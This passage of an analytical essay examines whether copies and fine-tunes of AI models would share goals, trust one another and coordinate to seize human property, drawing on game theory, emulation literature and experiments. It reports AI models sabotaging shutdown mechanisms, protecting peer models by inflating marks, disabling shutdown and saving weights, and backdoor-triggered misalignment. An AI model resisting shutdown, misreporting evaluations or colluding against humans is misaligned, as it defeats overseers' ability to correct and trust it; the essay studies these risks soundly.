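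Related models can be rivals because each pursues the same thing for itself, but fine-tunes can also be rivals because they have different goals for the world. Suppose that two competing banks fine-tune the same model, one to increase Bank A's profits and the other to increase Bank B's. Neither goal depends on which model achieves it, but the two goals conflict.

Copies of Bank A's fine-tune could all share one goal, and copies of Bank B's could share another. The original model's descendants would then form several factions, and each could fear being robbed by the others, as the nine rivals did. This would happen only if the banks' training changed the model's ultimate goals. If the training only taught the model banking, the two fine-tunes might compete in business and still side with each other over human property.

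A copy can change through long experience even if nobody trains it further. After running the same farm for twenty years, it may have extensive notes about the soil, the neighbours and its own plans. Its weights are still the same as every other copy's, so clearing the notes would restore the original, but the copy might not want that. If it has come to care about finishing its own projects on its own farm, it could lose something that the other copies can't preserve for it. If someone has also updated its weights with what it learned, it has become a fine-tune, and clearing the notes would no longer be enough to restore the original.

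Long-lived copies matter more than their number suggests, because a copy that runs for an hour has little time to accumulate savings. So many AI property owners would presumably have histories of their own. Assadi's condition for giving AIs rights is that their desires stay fairly constant across contexts. Copies can meet this condition and still have conflicting goals, since each can consistently want to own more for itself.

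### What counts as one AI

The definition in *If Anyone Builds It* doesn't help with these cases, because we would need to know whether the copies seriously compete before applying it.

Arbel and colleagues also count AIs by their goals, because a court can deter an AI only by penalizing something the AI cares about. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her, and the law must treat the twins as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty all her assets so that nobody can seize them. The law can deter these twins only by punishing both, so it should treat them as one agent.

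The twins are genetically identical in both versions of the story, just as copies have identical weights whatever their goals refer to. The objection about copies holds only if the copies resemble the twins who would give each other everything.

Arbel and colleagues also draw on John Locke's view that mental states belong to one thinker if they are disposed to interact with each other in the right way. Two copies in separate conversations might share a goal even though nothing one learns affects what the other does. They would be two agents by Locke's test but one by the test of the twins. The test of the twins is more relevant to the precedent argument, because humans' protection could come from AI owners not wanting to lose their property to each other. Separate memories matter more to how well the copies could coordinate.

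In practice, it may be hard to tell which AIs share a goal. In one scenario from *How to Count AIs*, an assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and brings in models from other companies, some of which no longer exist when investigators arrive. Even full records might not be enough, since two instances could behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. To deal with this, Arbel and colleagues propose letting AIs sort themselves into companies with others that share their goals.

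Kulveit doubts that there is one right way to count AI individuals. His essay is named after Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Someone can cut down one trunk without felling the others, yet by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth. An individual AI might similarly be a single conversation, all the copies of a model, or a family of models that keeps the same name and much the same character through updates. It might also be the character itself. Kulveit thinks the weights behind the polite assistant Claude could also support a sneaky character, whom he names Fraud. With enough data, developers could probably also recreate one character by fine-tuning a different model.

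Whether goals belong to the weights or to the character affects who would belong to a faction. If they belong to the weights, every copy of a model is a potential member. If they belong to the character, a copy prompted to play Fraud may no longer be a member, and another company's model that has learned to be Claude may be one. *The Pando Problem* warns that people who assume AIs are individuals in the human sense may think their goals are steadier than they are, and may also overlook cooperation among systems with no unified sense of self.

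### Copied human minds

Writers on brain emulation debated whether copies of a person would want the same things well before the question came up about language models. Hanson calls emulations "ems" and earlier called them "uploads". Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

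Superorganisms would have this advantage because they could delete workers without the workers objecting. Human productivity varies greatly with tiredness and boredom. A superorganism could save an emulation at its freshest and most alert, run a copy of that saved state for each short task, then delete the copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. The group could also try different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies, keep those that performed best and delete the rest. Emulations that wanted to go on living would resist these practices. If wages fell to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest gain in productivity would let superorganisms price those emulations out of the market.

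Copies start with the motives of the saved state they come from, but they may drift apart as their experiences differ. Members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before they drifted apart, which would keep their goals aligned. Shulman saw that this could produce an army or police force of any size whose members all had the same loyalties.

Shulman also describes how selfish emulations might end up with a common goal. Suppose A cares only about its own future selves and makes two copies, B and C, which it values equally. A will usually do best if B and C value each other equally too, so it has a reason to shape them that way before they exist. An own-account goal can therefore lead an agent to create copies that don't have one. Many people might also find it natural to identify with their copies. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers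 accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teleportation in which a machine destroys the body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. As he notes, the question was about one's future self, not about how two copies would regard each other.

Superorganisms would be dangerous enemies because they could accept huge losses. In Shulman's example, a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism would regard the deaths as no worse than its usual deletions, and would use the spoils to build new hardware and replace the dead. Shared goals therefore also lower C, the cost of the fight, which is the other factor that might have protected the humans.

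Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, observing that both evolution and human organisations produce closely shared values on a small scale and much more loosely shared values on a large scale. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and a team shares them more closely than a nation does. It may not be possible to copy a mind's values unchanged while the rest of the mind adapts. If copies adapt to different work, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Using only short-lived copies of one saved state would avoid this but limit innovation, because there may be no easy way to combine what many specialists have learned into one mind.

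This last point is weaker for AI models than for emulations. Developers can train one model on records of many copies' work and then run new copies of the updated model, so copies can learn from different jobs and still return to a common starting point. Today's copies also mostly start each task from the same weights and stop when the task ends, which is close to the routine Shulman imagined.

Hanson also thought that contracts and property rights would provide most of the gains that Shulman attributed to shared values. Emulations would need enforceable property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and could easily apply the same rules among copies of one person. That seems right, but it isn't enough to make the precedent argument work, because copies with a common goal could find separate property convenient for dividing up work and still not mind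 much if the rules changed. Hanson conceded that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would find it easier to share values, and denied only that the sharing would extend to much larger groups.

His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of such copies grouped into clans. Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) explains that a clan consists of all the ems that descend from a particular human. It includes copies of copies and slightly altered versions, so it corresponds to a model together with its fine-tunes. Because a clan is defined by descent, its members might want quite different things, whereas Shulman defined a superorganism by what its members are willing to do for it.

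Hanson does expect clan members to favour each other. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, another post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that copies of one person would have even stronger reasons to cooperate than family members do. But he points out that industrial economies grew by suppressing strong families, which gave jobs to relatives and discouraged people from moving. He expects em firms and cities to watch for the same nepotism and avoid relying on any one clan, which they would not need to do if copies were indifferent to one another. In his 2014 chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?*, he adds that ems would base their identity less on their individual personality and abilities, and more on their team. Copies of one person who worked for competing teams might then feel closer to their colleagues than to each other.

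Emulations are an imperfect guide to AI models because an emulation inherits the wants of the human who was scanned, including the wish to stay alive and do well. A superorganism of emulations has to overcome these self-interested goals. An AI model may or may not acquire such goals in training.

### Evidence from existing models

Experiments on language models offer evidence about how stable a model's values are across copies and after fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of eight questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were hostile or otherwise misaligned, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked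 for the same flawed code for a computer security class.

A company that fine-tunes a model for a narrow purpose can therefore change its behaviour in areas the company never considered, which counts against the assumption that all fine-tunes of one model will keep its values. The fine-tune gave acceptable answers about 80 per cent of the time, so even two copies with the same weights could express opposite attitudes to humans when asked the same question. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The broader misalignment then appeared only with the trigger, so copies of that model would have seemed to hold quite different values depending on whether their prompts contained it.

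There is also evidence that related models can become more alike when one is trained on another's output. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain sequence and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. The fine-tuned model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before. The preference generally did not pass between models built from different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned tendencies could spread in the same way.

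So if the two banks' fine-tunes learned from each other's output, they might pick up each other's dispositions without either bank noticing, while an unrelated model that learned from the same output would not. But a favourite animal is very different from a goal that guides decisions over years, and the experiment doesn't show that related models converge on common goals. If the trait that spread were a desire to own more, the models would compete harder as they became more alike.

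Neither experiment tested whether a model distinguishes between its own success and another copy's. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, came closer in 2025. Arbel and colleagues report that Palisade gave models tasks and then tried to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down than when told to let "yourself" be shut down. When the prompt said that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again after a shutdown, every model that had already resisted did so more.

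Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies, since they resisted less when other copies might survive. That is a possible reading, but the prompt changed two things at once. It stated that the model had no other copies and that the shutdown would be permanent, and either could have increased the resistance. Kulveit cautions more generally that what language models do in artificial-sounding dilemmas may tell us little about what they do elsewhere.

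The name a model uses for itself is even weaker evidence of what it wants. Assistants from other companies have sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT, probably because their training text included ChatGPT's output, but that is no reason to think they shared its goals.

All these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which newer systems have since overtaken, and none of the models owned anything. Even if Arbel and colleagues are right about o3, a copy could care a great deal that some copy of it keeps running and still compete with the others for property.

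## Whether copies can predict and trust one another

The second premise, that copies can predict and trust one another, faces its hardest test with copies that have own-account goals.

Even these copies should find it fairly easy to start a raid together. A copy that attacked the humans alone would probably fail, and a copy that stayed out of a successful raid would miss its share, so each wants to do what the others do. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives payoffs for a game of this type, called a stag hunt, in which two enemies choose between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. An enemy therefore does best by choosing limited war if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Copies planning a raid would face a similar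 choice, with joining the raid in place of limited war, and each could estimate what the others would do by asking what it would do itself.

Keeping the peace after the raid is a different problem. Suppose two copies have divided the humans' land and no court is left to enforce the division. Each gets 3 if both respect it, and 1 if both try to seize the other's half. If only one tries, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The copies therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as Salib and Goldstein's buyer and seller without a court.

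### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

A copy in this position may still expect its twin to do whatever it does. Correlated choice is the tendency of similar agents in similar situations to decide alike without communicating. Let p be the chance that the twin makes the same choice as the first copy, whichever choice that is. If the first copy respects the division, it can expect 3p, because it gets 3 when its twin does the same and nothing otherwise. If it seizes, it can expect p + 5(1 − p). A copy that treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's will therefore respect the division if

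3p > p + 5(1 − p)

which is true when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

A copy that counts only what its choice causes will seize the land instead. Its choice can't change what its twin does, and seizing gets it 5 rather than 3 if the twin doesn't seize, and 1 rather than 0 if the twin does. It would seize even if p were 100 per cent. Its twin reasons the same way, so both end up with 1.

Philosophers know this disagreement from Newcomb's problem. A person can take or leave a thousand dollars that he can see. Either way, he also gets a closed box, which contains a million dollars if a predictor has forecast that he will leave the thousand, and nothing otherwise. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two of these problems side by side, one for each prisoner. A good way to predict what someone will do is to watch a replica of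 him in a replica of his situation, and a fellow prisoner is a rough replica. Lewis allowed that a pattern of bits in a computer could be a replica too. Two copies of one AI model in similar situations would be much better replicas of each other than two human prisoners are.

Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand however reliable the predictor was, because whatever is in the closed box, a person who takes the thousand ends up with a thousand more than if he had left it. He also thought it rational to betray a partner however alike the two were. His paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* describes the other side as seeing a choice between a million and a thousand. Copies who saw their situation that way would think they were choosing between 3 and 1. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) defended a view of this kind for exact doubles. He argued that if he had a double in another half of the universe,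 he could get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here, since the double could not fail to throw one too. Leslie agreed that this would not be true causation, but thought it just as good for getting things done.

How alike copies must be to keep the peace depends on the payoffs. In Lewis's version, each prisoner gets a thousand by betraying the other and a million if the other does not betray him. A prisoner who treats his choice as evidence should stay loyal if he thinks the chance that they will choose alike is more than 50.05 per cent. In the copies' dilemma, the threshold is 71 per cent, and it would rise to 82 per cent if the lone attacker's payoff rose from 5 to 9. Copies that would keep the peace over a small prize may therefore fight over a larger one.

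Identical weights also do not guarantee that one copy's choice is evidence about another's, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose each copy independently has a 99 per cent chance of respecting the division. A copy that seizes still has a 99 per cent chance of facing one that respects it, so its choice is no evidence about the other's, and seizing is the better option on either way of reasoning. This is true even though the two copies' choices will match about 98 per cent of the time, which seems far above the threshold. Lewis made the same exception for prisoners who are alike only in choosing at random.

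Correlated choice would be no help, either, to a copy that had to move first. If one copy has visibly destroyed its weapons, its twin already knows what that copy has done and learns nothing about it from its own choice. The twin can then take 5 instead of 3, and will do so unless it keeps to some policy that it would have adopted beforehand. A strong copy that is deciding whether to rob a weak one is not in a twin dilemma at all, since the weak copy has no similar decision to make. (The strong copy's choice might be evidence about what a still stronger model would do to it, which "Whether a model would fear its successors" considers.)

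A copy can therefore predict another copy without being able to trust it. Two copies that care only about their own wealth and consider only what their actions cause can predict each other perfectly, and each will predict that the other will attack. Nobody has shown that advanced AIs would reason in one of these ways rather than the other, and it may depend on their training. "How copies behave together in experiments and incidents" covers what existing models do.

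As with any rival AIs, this distrust would protect humans only if taking their property made the copies less safe from each other, as it might if it also destroyed the courts that had kept peace among the copies. Each copy could be unusually sure of the danger, because it would know the others' intentions from its own. If the courts would keep working for AIs after humans had lost everything, this distrust would give the copies no reason to leave human property alone.

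### Private information and broken promises

Copies could also try to reach an agreement instead of relying on similar reasoning. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fail to agree even though war harms both sides. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, and any division that gives both more than that is better than war. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80, and no division can give both that much.

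Fearon found two main obstacles to agreement between rational states. Each side may have private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. The sides may also be unable to commit to a deal that both would prefer to war.

Shared weights would remove some disagreements between copies. People with the same facts can still disagree about who would win a war, because they are emotionally committed to one side or the question is too complicated. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, did not consider such disagreements fully rational, since two rational agents with the same information should reach the same conclusion. Copies with the same information would probably agree even when they were wrong. Goldstein expects humans and AIs to have more trouble agreeing, because they may analyse evidence in quite different ways and have no earlier wars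 with each other to learn from. So copies would probably reach agreements more easily with each other than with humans.

Private information is harder to remove because much of it would be in each copy's context, not in the weights they share. One copy might secretly buy many chips. A second copy could guess that the first would exaggerate its strength in a negotiation, because the second would do the same in its place, but it could not tell from this how many chips the first had.

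Revealing the truth can also weaken a side, as Fearon shows with the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region and knew how much its own army had improved, while the Russians thought it would never dare to attack. Japan could not correct them by telling them so, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Copies would have an advantage over governments because they could exchange complete records of what they had seen and done, but each would have reasons to leave things out. A copy that didn't know the other's strength would face the risk-return trade-off that Powell (2006) describes for states, in which a larger offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the side making it.

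The inability to commit is the more serious obstacle for copies because it remains even when both sides know everything. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Although they understand each other perfectly, neither can make a believable promise without a sheriff to enforce it. The threat of later punishment doesn't solve the problem, because the gunslinger who would carry it out would be dead.

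A change in the balance of power can cause the same problem. Suppose copies A and B control property that yields 100 a year for ten years, and a fight would settle who owns it for good but destroy a fifth of the remaining income. They are evenly matched now, so B can expect 400 from fighting at once. Next year, A will have enough chips to win nine times out of ten. B could then expect only 72 from fighting over the last nine years' income, and A would have no reason to leave it more than that. Even if A gave B all of the first year's income, B would end up with 172. B will therefore attack now, although each copy would get 500 if they shared the income equally for all ten years.

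Each copy in this example knows exactly what the other will do, and would do the same in its place. B needs A to promise how it will act once it is stronger, but having identical weights gives B no way to enforce that promise. A court could enforce it, as could some technology that let AIs bind themselves.

### Inspecting minds and building enforcers

One proposal is for AIs to exchange their source code, so that each can see that the other will keep its word. Guive Assadi doubts that this would make coordination problems disappear, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and are more like brains than like software whose behaviour an engineer can prove. He thinks sharing weights might help somewhat, but may not even give AIs an advantage over humans, since people can scan brains too.

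Copies would gain even less from exchanging weights, because they already have the same ones. They could confirm this with little computation by comparing short fingerprints of the weights, if they trusted the machines reporting them. If the fingerprints matched, a copy could conclude that its partner was as trustworthy as itself, so a copy that planned to cheat should expect its partner to cheat too.

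Assadi is more interested in simulation. In the AXRP interview, he said that before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand scenarios to see whether they would commit fraud. Copies could do this easily because each already has the model it needs, though it would also have to know the other's context. But if a copy found that its own model commits fraud in such situations, it would have reason to expect the same of every copy it might deal with, so it could not avoid the problem by choosing a different copy, as a person could by choosing a different partner.

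Copies could also use what Assadi calls a treaty bot, an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. He warns that one party could hide a back door in the bot while helping to build it, and that a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect the design. Copies are equally skilled, so they would not have the second problem. But back doors could be a worse problem for copies than for strangers, because each copy would know what the other tends to overlook. They could ask an unrelated model to check the bot, but then they would need to trust an outsider.

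If Anyone Builds It is much more optimistic about what AIs could achieve. AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty. If that proved too hard, they might redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy, or oversee the building of a third AI to represent their joint interests. This could take a lot of work, but unbreakable agreements would be enormously valuable. Humans would be left out because they could not offer a mind design of their own or tell an honest proposal from a fraudulent one.

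Assadi's point about opacity describes today's networks well, but it is weaker as a prediction about AIs that can redesign themselves. He agreed in the interview that researchers can already examine neural networks better than neuroscientists can examine brains. Filan added that developers can keep a record of everything that went into a model's training. But the reply describes abilities that AIs might acquire and gives no evidence that they will. A redesign could also run into the problem it was supposed to solve. Like the gunslinger who puts down his gun first, a copy that makes itself unable to cheat before its twin does would be exposed to a twin that can still cheat.

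If mind inspection worked perfectly, copies would have no special advantage, since unrelated AIs could use it too, and Assadi's exception for AIs without coordination problems would cover them all. Copies would have a real advantage in dealing with each other if inspection were possible but laborious. They could study their shared weights thoroughly once and apply the findings to every instance, while unrelated AIs would have to repeat the work for each new partner. Each copy would still need to check the other's context.

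### Copies with a common goal

The prisoner's dilemma disappears if both copies care only about their total wealth and not about who holds it. Their total is 6 if both respect the division, 5 if only one seizes and 2 if they fight. Each copy therefore gets the better total by not seizing, whatever its twin does. This holds even if it counts only the causal effects of its choice, so it doesn't need a promise, a court or a theory about how its twin's choice relates to its own. Not seizing is also always the better choice for a partly selfish copy, as long as the earlier measure k, the weight it gives its twin's wealth relative to its own, is more than two-thirds.

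The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of groups like this, which they called teams. Their 1972 book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, defines a team as an organisation whose members "have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2006). Radner (2018) adds that the members also share beliefs, but control different decisions and may base them on different information. The theory covers who should decide what, who should know what, and what rule each member should follow. It lies between the theory of individual choice and game theory, since nobody on a team has a reason to outwit anyone else. Most real organisations are not teams in this sense. The economist Theodore Groves points out that employees far down the hierarchy may pursue quite different objectives from the organisation's, especially when its leaders cannot monitor them.

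In an invented example, two copies each run a paperclip factory, and they have ten tonnes of steel between them. A factory makes 100 boxes of paperclips per tonne if it is in good condition and 60 if it is in bad condition. Each factory is equally likely to be in either condition, and only the copy running it knows which. If the copies split the steel equally without talking, they will make 800 boxes on average. If they first tell each other what condition their factories are in, they can send all the steel to a good one whenever there is one, which is three-quarters of the time, and their average rises to 900. The conversation is worth having if the time and resources it takes are worth less than the 100 extra boxes.

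Copies with a common goal can believe each other's reports because neither would gain by lying. If each instead wanted to make as many boxes as possible in its own factory, both would claim their machines were in good condition. The reports would be worthless, and the average would fall back to 800. A common goal therefore removes the incentive to misrepresent private information, though not the private information itself. Fearon considered the incentive just as important.

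Copies on a team can still fail together because they are alike. Lewis noted that partners may think alike because they share the same kind of irrationality, not because they are rational. If three independent advisers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority of them will be wrong about 3 per cent of the time. A majority of three copies that always make the same mistakes will still be wrong 10 per cent of the time. A faction of copies might all overestimate their chances of defeating the humans, and no member would notice the error. They might equally all overestimate the danger of attacking and leave humans alone for no good reason.

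A copy may also be unable to tell whether another copy is still on its team. Somebody might have retrained the other copy, perhaps to behave differently only when a trigger appears in its prompt. A reliable comparison of their weights could reveal this, but it would not reveal that a copy had been deceived, because its weights and goal would be unchanged. An enemy could persuade a copy that the others had been retrained and were about to attack, and the copy might then damage the team while trying to help it.

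### Accounts, prices and protection

Teams may have good reasons to use something that looks like private property. Radner describes team theory as a natural framework for studying decentralisation, including mechanisms that resemble markets. The paperclip factories could put a price of 80 boxes on each tonne of steel. A copy with good machines would buy, because it could make 100 boxes from a tonne, and a copy with bad machines would not. With thousands of factories, a price would greatly reduce communication, since each copy would need to know only the price and the state of its own machines. The copies would also need accounts showing who had bought what. Departments within a single company sometimes charge each other like this, although the company owns everything.

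Accounts and prices organise the copies' work in this example, but they don't protect one copy from another. If the team found a better way to allocate steel, it could cancel every balance, and no copy would object unless it thought the change would reduce total output. An own-account copy would object to losing its balance even if total output went up, because it needs property as protection. Both kinds of copy might keep identical accounts for years, and an observer who saw copies trading and respecting each other's holdings could not tell which kind they were.

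The risk that some copies have been altered or deceived is one reason for a team of copies to adopt stricter rules. Just as a bank limits how much money a single clerk can move, the team might forbid copies to use each other's resources without permission, to limit the damage one bad copy could do. Such a rule might protect humans for a while if it covered everyone's property, because any copy caught taking something would look suspicious. If the team often authorised seizures from humans, a copy acting for an enemy would be harder to spot.

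But the team could write the rule to cover only its own members' holdings, or announce a single seizure in advance so that nobody mistook it for sabotage. Sparing humans would also not deter an enemy who had gained control of a copy, since the enemy would never have shared the team's goal. Copies with a common goal could therefore respect one another's accounts and still remove humans from the ledger, and their own accounts would be just as useful as before.

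## How copies behave together in experiments and incidents

Copies of existing models sometimes cooperate, occasionally on a large scale. They may do so because they share a goal, because their choices are correlated, because their prompts give them the same instruction, or because one copy asked the others for help. Cooperation of the last two kinds would give a copy little assurance that the others would leave its property alone, since a developer can change an instruction and a copy can refuse a request.

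### Playing against oneself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a 20-round public goods game to test whether models behave differently when they think they are facing themselves. In each round, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. With two players, each point in the pool returns 0.8 to each of them, so contributing a point lowers a player's own score by 0.2 but raises the pair's total by 0.6.

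In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B, with 100 games for each combination of prompts. Some prompts said the opponent was another AI agent, and others falsely said the model was playing itself. The prompts also told each model to put collective welfare first, to maximise its own payoff, or only to follow the rules.

The effect of the opponent's name depended on these instructions. When both players had the selfish instruction, models told they were facing themselves contributed between 2.0 and 3.3 points more per round. When both had the collective instruction, they contributed between 0.4 and 2.8 points less. A general tendency to favor copies should have raised contributions in both cases. Long and Teplica suspect that the models were responding to the idea of an equally capable opponent, which may have made the cooperative ones more cautious.

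The selfish result also proved fragile in a second study, in which Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round. The effect on selfish pairs shrank to between a fall of 0.6 points and a rise of 0.5. Long and Teplica describe the differences as slightly less pronounced than before, which seems to understate the change for these pairs.

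Only the third study used real copies, with four instances of one model playing together for 50 games. With the collective instruction, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told that the others were copies. With the selfish instruction, its contributions did not change significantly, while Qwen3 contributed more when told and Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly under any instruction.

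Even a consistent rise would have been hard to interpret, because copies that share a goal would behave the same way as selfish copies that expect their choices to be correlated. Suppose a copy in the two-player game values its twin's points at k times its own. A contributed point is then worth 0.8 + 0.8k to it, so it should contribute if k is above 0.25. Now suppose the copy cares only about its own points, but thinks its twin will contribute a point with probability b if it does, and nothing if it doesn't. Its expected return is 0.8 + 0.8b, so it should contribute if b is above 0.25. In repeated rounds, a selfish player may also contribute now to encourage its opponent to contribute later.

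An experiment could distinguish correlated choice from a common goal by letting only one copy choose. If that copy can give points to a twin that has no decision to make, a common goal is still a reason to give them, but correlated choice is not.

### Cooperation with similar strangers

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma, which removed the incentive to cooperate that comes from repeated play. They told the models how similar the other player was to them, from 0 to 100 per cent, and ran each version ten times. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o betrayed its partner almost every time.

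Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, never cooperated at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed its partner at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but less often as similarity rose further, and never at 100 per cent. This decline disappeared when the prompt named a test as the source of the similarity score.

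This is good evidence of correlated choice. The models' written reasoning mostly focused on maximising their own payoff and seldom mentioned total welfare. As the similarity score rose, more of them reasoned that similar agents would decide alike. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's decision as something it could not affect, which left no reason to cooperate even with a perfect match. Written reasoning does not always reliably explain why a model acts as it does, but here it fits the models' choices.

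Existing models disagree about the twin dilemma, but this may change as models become more capable. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models tended to be more favourable to treating one's own choice as evidence about others. If that trend continues, copies with goals of their own may find it easier to trust each other than purely causal reasoners would.

But this trust might extend beyond copies. Kundu and colleagues also cite Za, Panos and Cuheln, who found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason as it did, not on whether the two were the same model. When Kundu and colleagues showed models the answers and explanations of another developer's model, the models usually judged it highly similar to themselves. A faction built on correlated choice might then include most AIs, leaving humans with fewer potential defenders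 than if it included only one model's copies.

Cooperation based on similarity might also be unreliable. Some models cooperated because of similarity scores that, according to the prompt, came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised these scores as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. An agent that trusted others because of such scores would be easy to rob of its savings. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players. If each of eight other copies independently has a 90 per cent chance of following a copy's lead, the chance that all eight do so is only 43 per cent.

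Other experiments show that identical weights do not guarantee cooperation. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) put copies of one model into groups without a manager or any way to communicate, and let each copy contribute up to 20 tokens. Claude's copies cooperated 100 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's 64 per cent, Grok's 16 per cent and Qwen's 0 per cent. Claude's copies contributed 10 tokens on average. If the group gained most when everyone contributed everything, as is usual in such games, even Claude's copies contributed only half of what a team with a common goal would.

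Instructions can also outweigh the disposition that the weights produce. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compared strategies that models generated under aggressive, cooperative and neutral prompts. Claude 4.6's neutral strategies always cooperated with each other, and its aggressive ones never did. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperation rate fell from 88 per cent under neutral prompts to below 1 per cent under aggressive ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies still cooperated 41 per cent of the time, so models differ in how much a prompt can change their cooperation. The drops in cooperation came from following the prompt, so an owner who wanted copies to compete could apparently often get them to do so by asking.

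### Copies as rival sellers

Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. A market is an obvious place for this, but high prices would not show that the sellers shared a goal. In a hypothetical market, two copies sell the same item, which costs each $4 to supply. A hundred customers will each pay up to $10 for one, buying from the cheaper seller or splitting evenly if the prices match. If both copies charge $10, each makes a $300 profit. If one cuts its price to $9, it makes $500 and the other makes nothing.

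If both copies keep charging $10, they may want the largest combined profit, or each may expect the other to make the same choice. Each might also fear a price war or have been told to put long-run profit first, and either of these reasons can lead ordinary companies with no loyalty to each other to keep prices high.

Raising one copy's cost to $7 would be a more informative test. If both copies keep selling at $10, that copy earns $150 and the other earns $300. Sending every customer to the cheaper supplier would raise their combined profit from $450 to $600. If the copies had a common goal, the one with the higher cost would give up its $150 without asking for anything, but if it were acting on its own account, it would want to be paid. The experimenter would have to avoid telling the copies to maximise their combined profit, because that instruction could also lead a copy to give up its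 $150 without asking for payment.

### Protecting other models

The shutdown experiments come closer to testing whether models cooperate without being told to. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave a model a task that could lead to another model's shutdown, such as marking the other model's work. Models sometimes inflated the marks, disabled the shutdown, or tried to save the other model's weights. All eight models tested protected their peers in some way, at rates of up to 99 per cent, and did so more for peers that had cooperated in the past. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting a peer (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). The model learned about the relationship from documents it read during the task.

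This is more than simple obedience to a prompt, but it isn't clear evidence of a common goal. Potter and colleagues varied how well the peer had behaved, which tests loyalty to a trusted colleague rather than to a copy. A model that wanted the same outcome whichever copy produced it would have reason to protect a peer's usefulness. It would care whether the peer had been pleasant to work with only as a sign of that usefulness.

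*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, added a comparison that replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose his job after a low score, and kept the history of the relationship the same. Across four models, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. A larger sample might still show a small difference, but the result is evidence against a strong loyalty to AIs as such. It also suggests a kind of sympathy that might protect human owners, though the precedent argument does not rely on it.

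The replication confirmed that models protected trusted peers more, although some of the rates changed. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they ran Gemini again. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected peers less, so models may not protect peers more as they become more capable.

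### The Hugging Face incident

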